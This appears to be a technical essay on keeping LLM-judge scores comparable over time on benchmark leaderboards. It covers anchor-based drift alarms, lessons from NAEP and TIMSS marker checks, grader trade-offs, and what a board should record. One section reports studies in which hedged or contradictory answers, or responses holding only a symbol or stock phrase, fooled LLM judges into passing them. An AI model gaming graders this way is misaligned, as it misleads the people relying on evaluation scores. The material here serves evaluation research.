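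Stable anchor marks are also weak evidence that the judge is unchanged on responses that differ from the anchors. If all the anchors are short and an update makes the judge harsher on long answers, the anchors' marks will not move, and a new model that writes longer answers will seem to have got worse.

Even an unchanged judge can make different errors when grading a new model's responses, as Fiedler's biology test showed. Adding human-marked responses from each new model helps with both problems, as long as the original anchors stay in the set.

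### An alarm for the judge

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li uses anchors to monitor a product in daily use. A judge grades a sample of the product's responses, and the main alarm goes off if quality seems to fall. The alarm could mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter, so Li adds a second alarm that depends only on the anchors.

In the main setup, the judge marks one randomly chosen anchor out of 200 after every fifth response. A program takes the gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and compares it with the average gap at the start. It then updates an imaginary bet that the judge has become more lenient. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and each anchor multiplies the stake by

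1 + λ × (new gap − starting average),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the program sets from earlier anchors only. A second bet, that the judge has become stricter, uses the same formula with the difference reversed.

While the judge stays the same, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake does not tend to grow. After the judge changes, one of the bets wins more than it loses, and its stake compounds. If every anchor multiplied the stake by 1.1, the stake would pass 100 after 49 anchors.

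In a fair game, the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. One of Li's datasets has five grading criteria, which makes ten bets. The anchor alarm goes off when any stake reaches 100, so the chance that it ever goes off falsely is at most 10%.

Li's rule then combines the two alarms:

- If neither goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or soon enough after it, the judge has changed.
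- If the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not follow in time, the product has changed.

The time allowed is called the guard window and is counted in responses. The rule needs it because a stricter judge also lowers the product's marks, which can set off the main alarm first. If the judge and the product change together, the rule is meant to report only the change in the judge, because the main alarm was based on the changed judge's marks. A real decline in the product can therefore go unreported until the team sets a new baseline for the judge.

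### How well the alarm worked

Li tested the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (chatbot responses) and TL;DR (summaries). Each simulated stream had 1,200 responses, and the judge changed after the first 300. In one test, changing the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average marks by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the number of runs, out of 60, in which the rule reported a changed judge.

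| Anchors | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50, one after every 20 responses | 4 | 4 |
| 150, one after every 8 responses | 37 | 23 |
| 200, one after every 5 responses | 60 | 50 |

The smallest setup marks only 45 anchors in the 900 responses after the change, while the largest marks 180. When the largest setup caught the change, it typically needed 100 to 110 anchor marks to do so. The small setup probably failed because it marked too few anchors in the time available, though Li varied the size of the set and the frequency of marking together. (Elsewhere the paper gives 97% instead of 60 out of 60, probably because two of the alarms came before the change.)

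This test could not have produced a "product" verdict, because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling marks. For a harder test, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered its average marks by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. The product also got worse in half of the 120 runs on each dataset, but the right verdict under Li's rule was always "judge". The table shows how many runs wrongly ended in a "product" verdict.

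| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses | 29 | 5 |
| 150 responses | 18 | 1 |
| 300 responses | 10 | 0 |

A longer window's only drawback is the extra time. TL;DR had fewer errors because the strict prompt shifted its scores more, so the anchor alarm went off sooner.

Too few anchors can be worse than none, because they can give a team a confident but wrong diagnosis when it would otherwise know that it could not tell whether the product or the judge had changed. When Li artificially lowered the judge's marks by 0.25 and used the smallest anchor setup, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With the largest setup, it made this error in 0 and 5 runs, respectively.

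The 60 runs reuse the same stored marks in different random streams. A result of 60 out of 60 therefore shows that the method reliably catches this one change, but gives little idea of what share of version changes it would catch. Because the marks were stored, an anchor also got the same mark every time it came up, whereas a live judge would be less consistent. Li pools anchors from all topics, so a change that affected only the judge's marking of programming questions, for example, would take longer to detect.

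### Why constant checking raises false alarms

Li compared the betting method with running a z-test on the most recent anchor marks every time a new one arrives, which the paper calls standard industry practice. The z-test divides the difference between the recent and starting averages by its standard error, and Li used the usual 5% threshold.

On streams where nothing changed, the repeated z-test raised an alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% of the time on TL;DR. When the judge did change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR.

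The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and the probability of at least one false alarm rises with each further test. After 14 independent tests, it is already 51%. A stream of 1,200 responses with an anchor after every fifth response gives 240 anchor marks and almost as many tests. Neighbouring tests share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to occur together, but the 75% probability of a false alarm is still what about 27 independent tests would produce.

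The betting method's bound on false alarms covers the whole stream, however often someone checks it. The method raised false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged streams on each dataset. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, after tuning it on unchanged streams. Its false-alarm rates were low (8% and 3%), but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

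### From a live stream to a frozen suite

A team with a frozen suite uses its judge in batches, perhaps once a month when a new model comes out. It can have the judge mark the whole anchor set before each batch, and again afterwards if the batch takes days. It doesn't need a guard window, because it can wait for the anchor marks before publishing a score. If those marks have changed, it can regrade the stored responses before it publishes.

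Repeated testing is still a problem, on a smaller scale. Monthly checks over two years make 24 tests. If they were independent, a 5% threshold would give a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% per test keeps that chance below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. The looser threshold may be the better choice here, since a false alarm only leads to some regrading, whereas a false alarm about a live product might lead a company to withdraw a version that works.

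### How school tests check their markers

School testing has a similar problem with human markers, who can become stricter or more lenient from one round of tests to the next. To check for this, current markers regrade answers from earlier rounds in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, and in TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science.

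For TIMSS 2023, each country's markers regraded 200 answers from the previous round for each repeated question, as part of their normal work (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024, *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*). The marking instructions for those questions had to stay the same. NAEP markers sometimes regrade answers from further back, such as the 2012 reading answers they graded again in 2020, which are covered in NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

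NCES, the US statistics agency that runs NAEP, compares the two sets of marks while marking is still going on. According to NCES's *t statistics*, supervisors calculate

t = average change in the marks / standard error of that average.

If t is below −1.5 or above 1.5, marking stops until the supervisor and trainer agree on a remedy, usually discussing sample answers or retraining the markers. With many answers, this limit gives a false alarm in about 15% of checks, far more than the usual 5%, but a false alarm only pauses the marking.

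Suppose markers regrade 200 answers, passing 12 that earlier markers failed and failing 4 that earlier markers passed. The marks agree on 92% of answers, and t is 2.0, so marking stops. If the 16 changes had been 8 in each direction, agreement would still be 92%, but t would be 0 because the markers would be no more lenient than before. A team that tracks only how often its judge agrees with earlier marks would miss this difference.

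NCES also compares agreement between years with agreement between two markers in the earlier year. For questions with two or three possible marks, the two figures should be within 8 points of each other. Zhang and Yang's order test for LLM judges follows the same logic.

Agreement in TIMSS is usually high, averaging 97% for fourth-grade mathematics in the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*. But a high average can hide low agreement on one question. In the Center's *TIMSS 2011 Trend Scoring Reliability for the Fourth Grade Constructed-response Science Items*, Italy averaged 91%, with only 49% agreement on its worst item. An LLM judge that has changed how it grades one kind of question could also pass a check of average agreement.

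The way evaluators choose responses for regrading can also make a judge seem to have changed when it hasn't. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that both the agreement rate and t can then be badly misleading. As an invented example, suppose 90% of responses are correct and an LLM judge flips 5% of its marks at random. A team picks 100 responses that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, then has the same judge mark them again. About a third of the failed responses were correct but had failed by chance, and most of these now pass. About 34 of the failed responses pass and about 6 of the passed ones fail, so the pass rate rises by 14 points although the judge is the same.

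Weighting the results to match the full set of responses removes this bias from the average. A team can also avoid the bias by choosing anchors at random or based on human marks instead of the judge's.

### The reading scores of 1986

Regrading could not solve NAEP's best-known puzzle, because the problem came from how pupils took the test. Between 1984 and 1986, the average reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell steeply, while those of 13-year-olds rose slightly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials doubted the result, partly because other reading tests showed no such fall, and delayed publication.

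Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the test itself but could not estimate their effect from the existing data. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, list the changes:

- The 1984 questions appeared again in 1986, but in different groups and positions.
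- Reading shared a booklet with mathematics and science instead of writing.
- Each section had one or two more minutes and more questions.
- The ink colour and the length of the printed lines were different, and pupils filled in ovals instead of circling their answers.

Most members of a review panel blamed the declines in NAEP scores on the test's design and administration. Rothman's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988) reported one dissent, from Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, who argued that the declines were real.

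In a 1988 experiment, NAEP drew two equivalent random samples of pupils at each age and gave one the 1984 test and the other the 1986 test. Their average scores differed by 2 to 8 points, depending on age. The larger differences exceeded every change in reading scores that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

In the resulting report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988. Chall was therefore partly right, but the steep falls probably came from asking the old questions in a new setting. NAEP still left the 1986 results out of its trend, because nobody fully understood them.

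The scores of 13-year-olds rose in 1986, but the later analysis found a slight decline at that age too. The new booklets had probably raised their scores while lowering those of 17-year-olds. This interaction resembles the one between models and judges, but is much larger. A single correction for all ages would have made the 13-year-olds' results less accurate.

A language model's harness corresponds to NAEP's test booklet, so the equivalent of NAEP's experiment is to run the same model under both the old harness and the new one. Mazzeo and von Davier report that NAEP now assumes any change to the test could matter, and runs a "bridge study" of this kind when it changes the design. NAEP needed new samples of pupils for its experiment because the 9-year-olds of 1984 were 13 by 1988, but a team that has kept a model's weights can test the same model again.

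## Which grader suits which items on a long-running board?

Regrading, anchor sets and bridge studies all take work. A team will need them less often if, for each kind of item, it chooses a grader whose marks it can still reproduce in three years.

| | Exact match | Unit tests and other programs | Judge with a reference answer | Judge with a rubric, or comparing two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
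| What it can test | Answers with one agreed form | Anything a program can run or measure | Free answers to questions with one right answer | Almost any written work |
| Agreement with people | High for letters and labels, poor for free text | High if the tests require only what the task asks for | Close to the agreement between two people, if the judge is good | Varies greatly with the task and the judge |
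| Repeatability over years | Complete, if the team stores the code | Nearly complete, if it also stores the software that the tests need | Good with stored weights, doubtful with a commercial judge | The same, but a new judge can shift scores more |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Little to run, a lot to write | One short model call per response | Often several calls with long inputs |
| Ease of audit | Anyone can trace a mark | Anyone who can read the tests can trace a mark | A reader can compare two short answers | A reader has to assess the work again |

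With exact match, the team can keep the grading rule fixed for as long as the board runs, but it can ask only questions whose answers fit the rule. An LLM judge allows free-form answers, but the team has to monitor the judge as well as the models it is measuring.

### What multiple choice leaves out

Multiple choice suits exact match because every answer is a letter. But picking the right option can be much easier than producing the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. The model was right on 41% of MMLU-Pro's items, where guessing would give about 10%, and on 39% of MMLU's, where guessing would give 25%. In one biology item, the right option is much longer than the other nine. A model that also sees the question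 may not use such clues, but you can't tell from its score whether it did.

The researchers then removed the options and had models write their own answers. A judge marked each answer either unaided or by comparing it with the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. They first tested the judges on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and treated Math-Verify's marks as correct. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

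| Grader | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |

If half of the answers are correct and a grader passes half, a π of 0.97 means that it grades 98.5% of all the answers correctly, and a π of 0.72 means 86%. A tiny model with the reference answer graded better than a model about 400 times its size without it. The figure for multiple choice is low because the model often picked the right option for a problem that it got wrong when it had to write the answer, not because letters were misread.

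To test judges on answers in words, two of the researchers marked four models' responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions by hand. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to have one right answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Good judges that saw the reference answer agreed with a human marker about as closely as the two markers agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that didn't see it did much worse, and the strongest of them erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. The comparison somewhat favours judges with the reference because the human markers used it too, so a judge that rightly overruled a faulty reference would have counted as wrong.

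Several of the 17 models also changed rank when they wrote free answers instead of choosing from options, and scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points. Switching among three answer-matching judges did not significantly change any ranking. The study tests both single answers and rankings, but only at one date, so it doesn't show how well either answer format tracks successive models over the years.

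Free-form answers cost no more in total to collect and grade than multiple-choice answers, because models write longer responses when given options. But converting an existing multiple-choice suite shrinks it, since many questions make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their data this way, with especially heavy losses in law, psychology and history. Grading against a reference answer also limits what a suite can ask, though less than exact match does.

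### Exact match and judges on the same free answers

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of grader on questions about short texts. Eight models answered questions from four datasets, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers, eight for each of 161 questions. On average, exact match correlated at 0.22 with the human marks, and a looser rule that counts shared words correlated at 0.40. The best of three LLM judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85 when given the text and the reference answer.

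The figure for exact match is probably too low. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the human-marked sample matched exactly, yet 34% to 61% of its answers matched on the full question sets. The two calculations may have normalised answers differently.

The study uses human marks to test agreement on single answers and does not follow models over time. But its scores for two sizes of one model on 1,018 DROP questions, given in the table, show what a board might have recorded. Each judge marked only the answers that exact match had rejected.

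| Grader | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2 72B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18.1% | 13.9% | −4.2 |
| Exact match, then Mistral 7B | 65.2% | 82.1% | +16.9 |
| Exact match, then Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 84.6% | +30.2 |
| Exact match, then Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.5% | 78.3% | +29.8 |

All three judges show a large gain, though its size varies, while exact match shows a loss. The larger model probably added more words or units to its answers.

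A judge on a long-running board also has to grade answer styles that nobody foresaw. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models answer MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions in four ways: briefly, at length, with several answers when unsure, and with the right answer followed by a contradictory wrong one. Four judges compared the responses with the reference answers.

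The altered responses generally scored lower than the brief ones. When judges could only pass or fail a response, hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of GPQA-Diamond questions. When they could give partial credit, hedging raised the mark on 13% to 49% of questions, though even a rise of 0.1 counted. Pass-or-fail marks therefore look safer for a board. Gemma-2-2B was far more generous than the other three judges, and passed every response in some groups of GPQA-Diamond questions.

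Of the three studies, this one is closest to a board's problem because it varies how a model writes, but it too covers only one date. Its evidence is better on length than on hedging, because the hedging prompt told models they need not be accurate. The lower scores may therefore reflect worse answers, and nobody marked the responses by hand. Cruder tricks can also get past an LLM judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests with responses that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. As judges, GPT-4o passed 14.6% of these responses and Llama-3-70B passed 80.6%.

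### A number, a fact, a code change and a report

A program should grade numerical answers. The prompt can specify the unit and number of decimal places and ask for the number alone in a marked field. The team should set the tolerance before it sees any results. It should also watch for changes in rounding, because a successor that rounds more coarsely would lose points without calculating any worse. For example, Chandak and colleagues required an error below 1%, so 0.333 passes as an answer for 1/3, but 0.33 just fails, with an error of 1.005%.

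Items with short factual answers suit a judge that is given a reference answer, preferably an open-weight model that the team can store. The judge need not be large, since Qwen3-4B did well at this. A lenient judge may, however, reward a new model for giving fuller answers. In the data from Ho and colleagues, the judge's marks correlated with human marks at 0.86 for names but only 0.35 for occupations. The reference answer to one question was "actor", and a model listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer. The human marker failed this answer, but the judge passed it. The grading prompt should specify how to mark answers that list extra items.

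Even a strong judge can distort a small gap between models on such questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol as judge agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of responses and ranked four models in the same order as they did. But it scored every model higher than the annotators did, by 0.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which widened the gap between those two from 1.5 points to 2.6.

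The team should grade code changes by running tests. *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark of 100 data-engineering tasks, gave two LLM judges the same rubrics that its grading scripts follow. It kept the scripts because they run each output against a live database, while a judge only reads it. The experiment treated the scripts' marks as the truth, so it could not have revealed errors in them. With tests, the false change to watch for is one caused by the conditions under which they run. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, from 60 seconds to 300 because the old limit had failed programs that were slow but correct. Under the old limit, a busier server or a successor model that wrote slower programs would have looked like a loss of skill.

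Tests cannot measure the readability of code, so a team may want an LLM judge to grade it. Raschka recommends keeping the scores from automatic checks and judges separate, which makes failures easier to diagnose. Reporting them on separate lines of the board also keeps a change of judge from affecting the test results.

An open-ended report needs a judge with a rubric, ideally split into many yes-or-no checks. Programs can handle some of these checks, such as whether a cited file exists. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents share a computer and interfere with each other, assigns 34.9% of its 3,284 checks to programs and the rest to a judge. The judge marked each of its checks three times, and 97.5% of the verdicts were unanimous, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

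In reported scores, a change of judge can be mistaken for a change in the model, especially on questions of overall preference. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of responses on which people had already voted. The judges' median agreement with the votes was a Cohen's κ of only 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People disagree about such pairs too, so no judge could have reached 1. But the judges also ranked the nine systems differently. Two of them ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking, while another ordered 15 differently.

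### A rule first, then a judge

Many teams combine the two kinds of grader, usually by letting a rule pass the answers that clearly match the reference and sending the rest to a judge. Huang and colleagues tested this hybrid with Math-Verify as the rule. Adding a judge raised the share of correct answers recognised by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the answers the hybrid passed were still right. The hybrid also beat some small judges used alone, because their reasoning sometimes led them to reject an easy match.

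Combining programs with an LLM judge can also save money. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), programs compared pairs of responses and passed only the uncertain pairs to a judge. With OLMo-2-7B as the judge, this method raised accuracy by 5% and processed responses 2.9 times as fast as the judge alone.

On a board, the problem is that the share of answers that reaches the judge depends on how the candidate model writes. For example, an old and a new model might each answer 400 of 500 items correctly. The rule matches 95% of the old model's correct answers but only 60% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model adds units. The rule matches no wrong answers. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers it receives and 10% of the wrong ones.

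| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the rule passes | 380 | 240 |
| Answers sent to the judge | 120 | 260 |
| Correct answers the judge passes | 18 | 144 |
| Wrong answers the judge passes | 10 | 10 |
| Score | 81.6% | 78.8% |

The score falls by 2.8 points although the models are equally good and neither the rule nor the judge has changed. With θ for true accuracy and q1 for the judge's sensitivity, as before, the false change is

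θ × (1 − q1) × change in the share of correct answers that the rule passes,

or 0.8 × 0.1 × (−0.35) = −0.028. With a judge whose sensitivity is 98%, the false drop would be less than 0.6 points.

If the judge graded every item instead, both models would score 74%. That is further from the true 80% than either hybrid score, but the difference between the models would be correct because the same error rates apply to both. A more accurate grader can therefore be worse for comparing models. The hybrid also makes a change of judge harder to interpret, because switching to the judge with 98% sensitivity would raise the old model's score by 0.3 points and the new model's by 2.6.

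A team that keeps the hybrid can still catch this if it publishes the share of answers that went to the judge, which here jumped from 24% to 52%, or has the judge mark every answer in the background. Artificial Analysis has a judge mark every answer in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis. A numerical check then overrides the judge when an answer plainly equals the reference, so it can only change a fail to a pass. Each override shows the team a judge error without needing a human to mark the answer.

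### The mix in Artificial Analysis's index

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, combines nine evaluations and uses every kind of grader except plain matching of option letters:

| Grader | Evaluations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt v2, AutomationBench-AA | 40% |
| Tests and a judge | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
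| Judge with reference answers | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | 25% |
| Judges with rubrics or pairs of responses | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 20% |

The choice of grader depends largely on the type of item. Programs grade work done in a terminal or a simulated office system, and LLM judges grade factual answers and documents. Artificial Analysis still uses regular expressions to extract option letters for two multiple-choice tests outside the index.

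LLM judges help grade 60% of the index. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which together make up 30% of the index. Using one judge for three tests means fewer models to check, but all three scores may shift at once when that judge is retired.

An evaluation's scoring rule can magnify a small change in the judge's error rate. GDP.pdf tests models on questions about long professional documents, with about 13 criteria per task, and a response passes only if it meets them all. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a response meets, at random. A flawless response then passes 0.99¹³, or 88%, of the time. If a new judge wrongly fails 2%, the pass rate drops to 77%. A perfect model's score would fall by 11 points, while the average share of criteria met, which Artificial Analysis also reports, would fall by only one point.

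### What a board should record

A score on its own cannot be checked later. For every model, a team should keep:

- the full response to every item, with the date and the harness version
- the answer that the grader extracted, which shows whether a failure lay in extraction or comparison
- the version of the grading code, and for a judge also the model snapshot, settings, prompt and raw output
- the number of responses or verdicts that the code could not read, and how it marked them
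- in a hybrid, which answers the rule settled and which went to the judge

Teams most often neglect responses from which the grader can't extract an answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) studied graders for multiple-choice questions about images, including those in MMAD, a benchmark on whether industrial parts have defects. If MMAD's code finds no option letter in a response, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the response. One model replied "The object is a nail", and the code recorded this as "Yes", which happened to be correct.

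MMAD's rule raised two models' scores by 21 and 22 points compared with marking unreadable responses wrong, even though the responses were identical. Scores did not change for three other models, which always gave a clear letter. The researchers read 110 of the unreadable responses and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong would also be inaccurate, because 17% gave the right answer in words. On a board that uses MMAD's rule, a new version of a model that learned to answer with a letter would lose its unearned points and seem to have got worse. Hasan and Lwowski advise publishing the share of responses that break the format, along with scores under at least two rules.

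Finally, a board needs to mark where scores stop being comparable. When Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000 and corrected some of them, it gave the test a new version number and warned readers not to compare scores across versions. It also warns against comparing its GDP.pdf scores with those of Surge AI, the benchmark's developer, because the two companies use different judges and prepare the documents differently. Other changes go unannounced. MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, searches the whole response for an answer, while its successor MMMU-Pro searches only the text after the last "Answer:". According to Hasan and Lwowski, neither benchmark's paper mentions the difference.

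On a chart, the line should stop at such a break and a new one should begin. If the team grades a few models under both versions, readers can see how much the scores shift and whether the shift is the same for each model.
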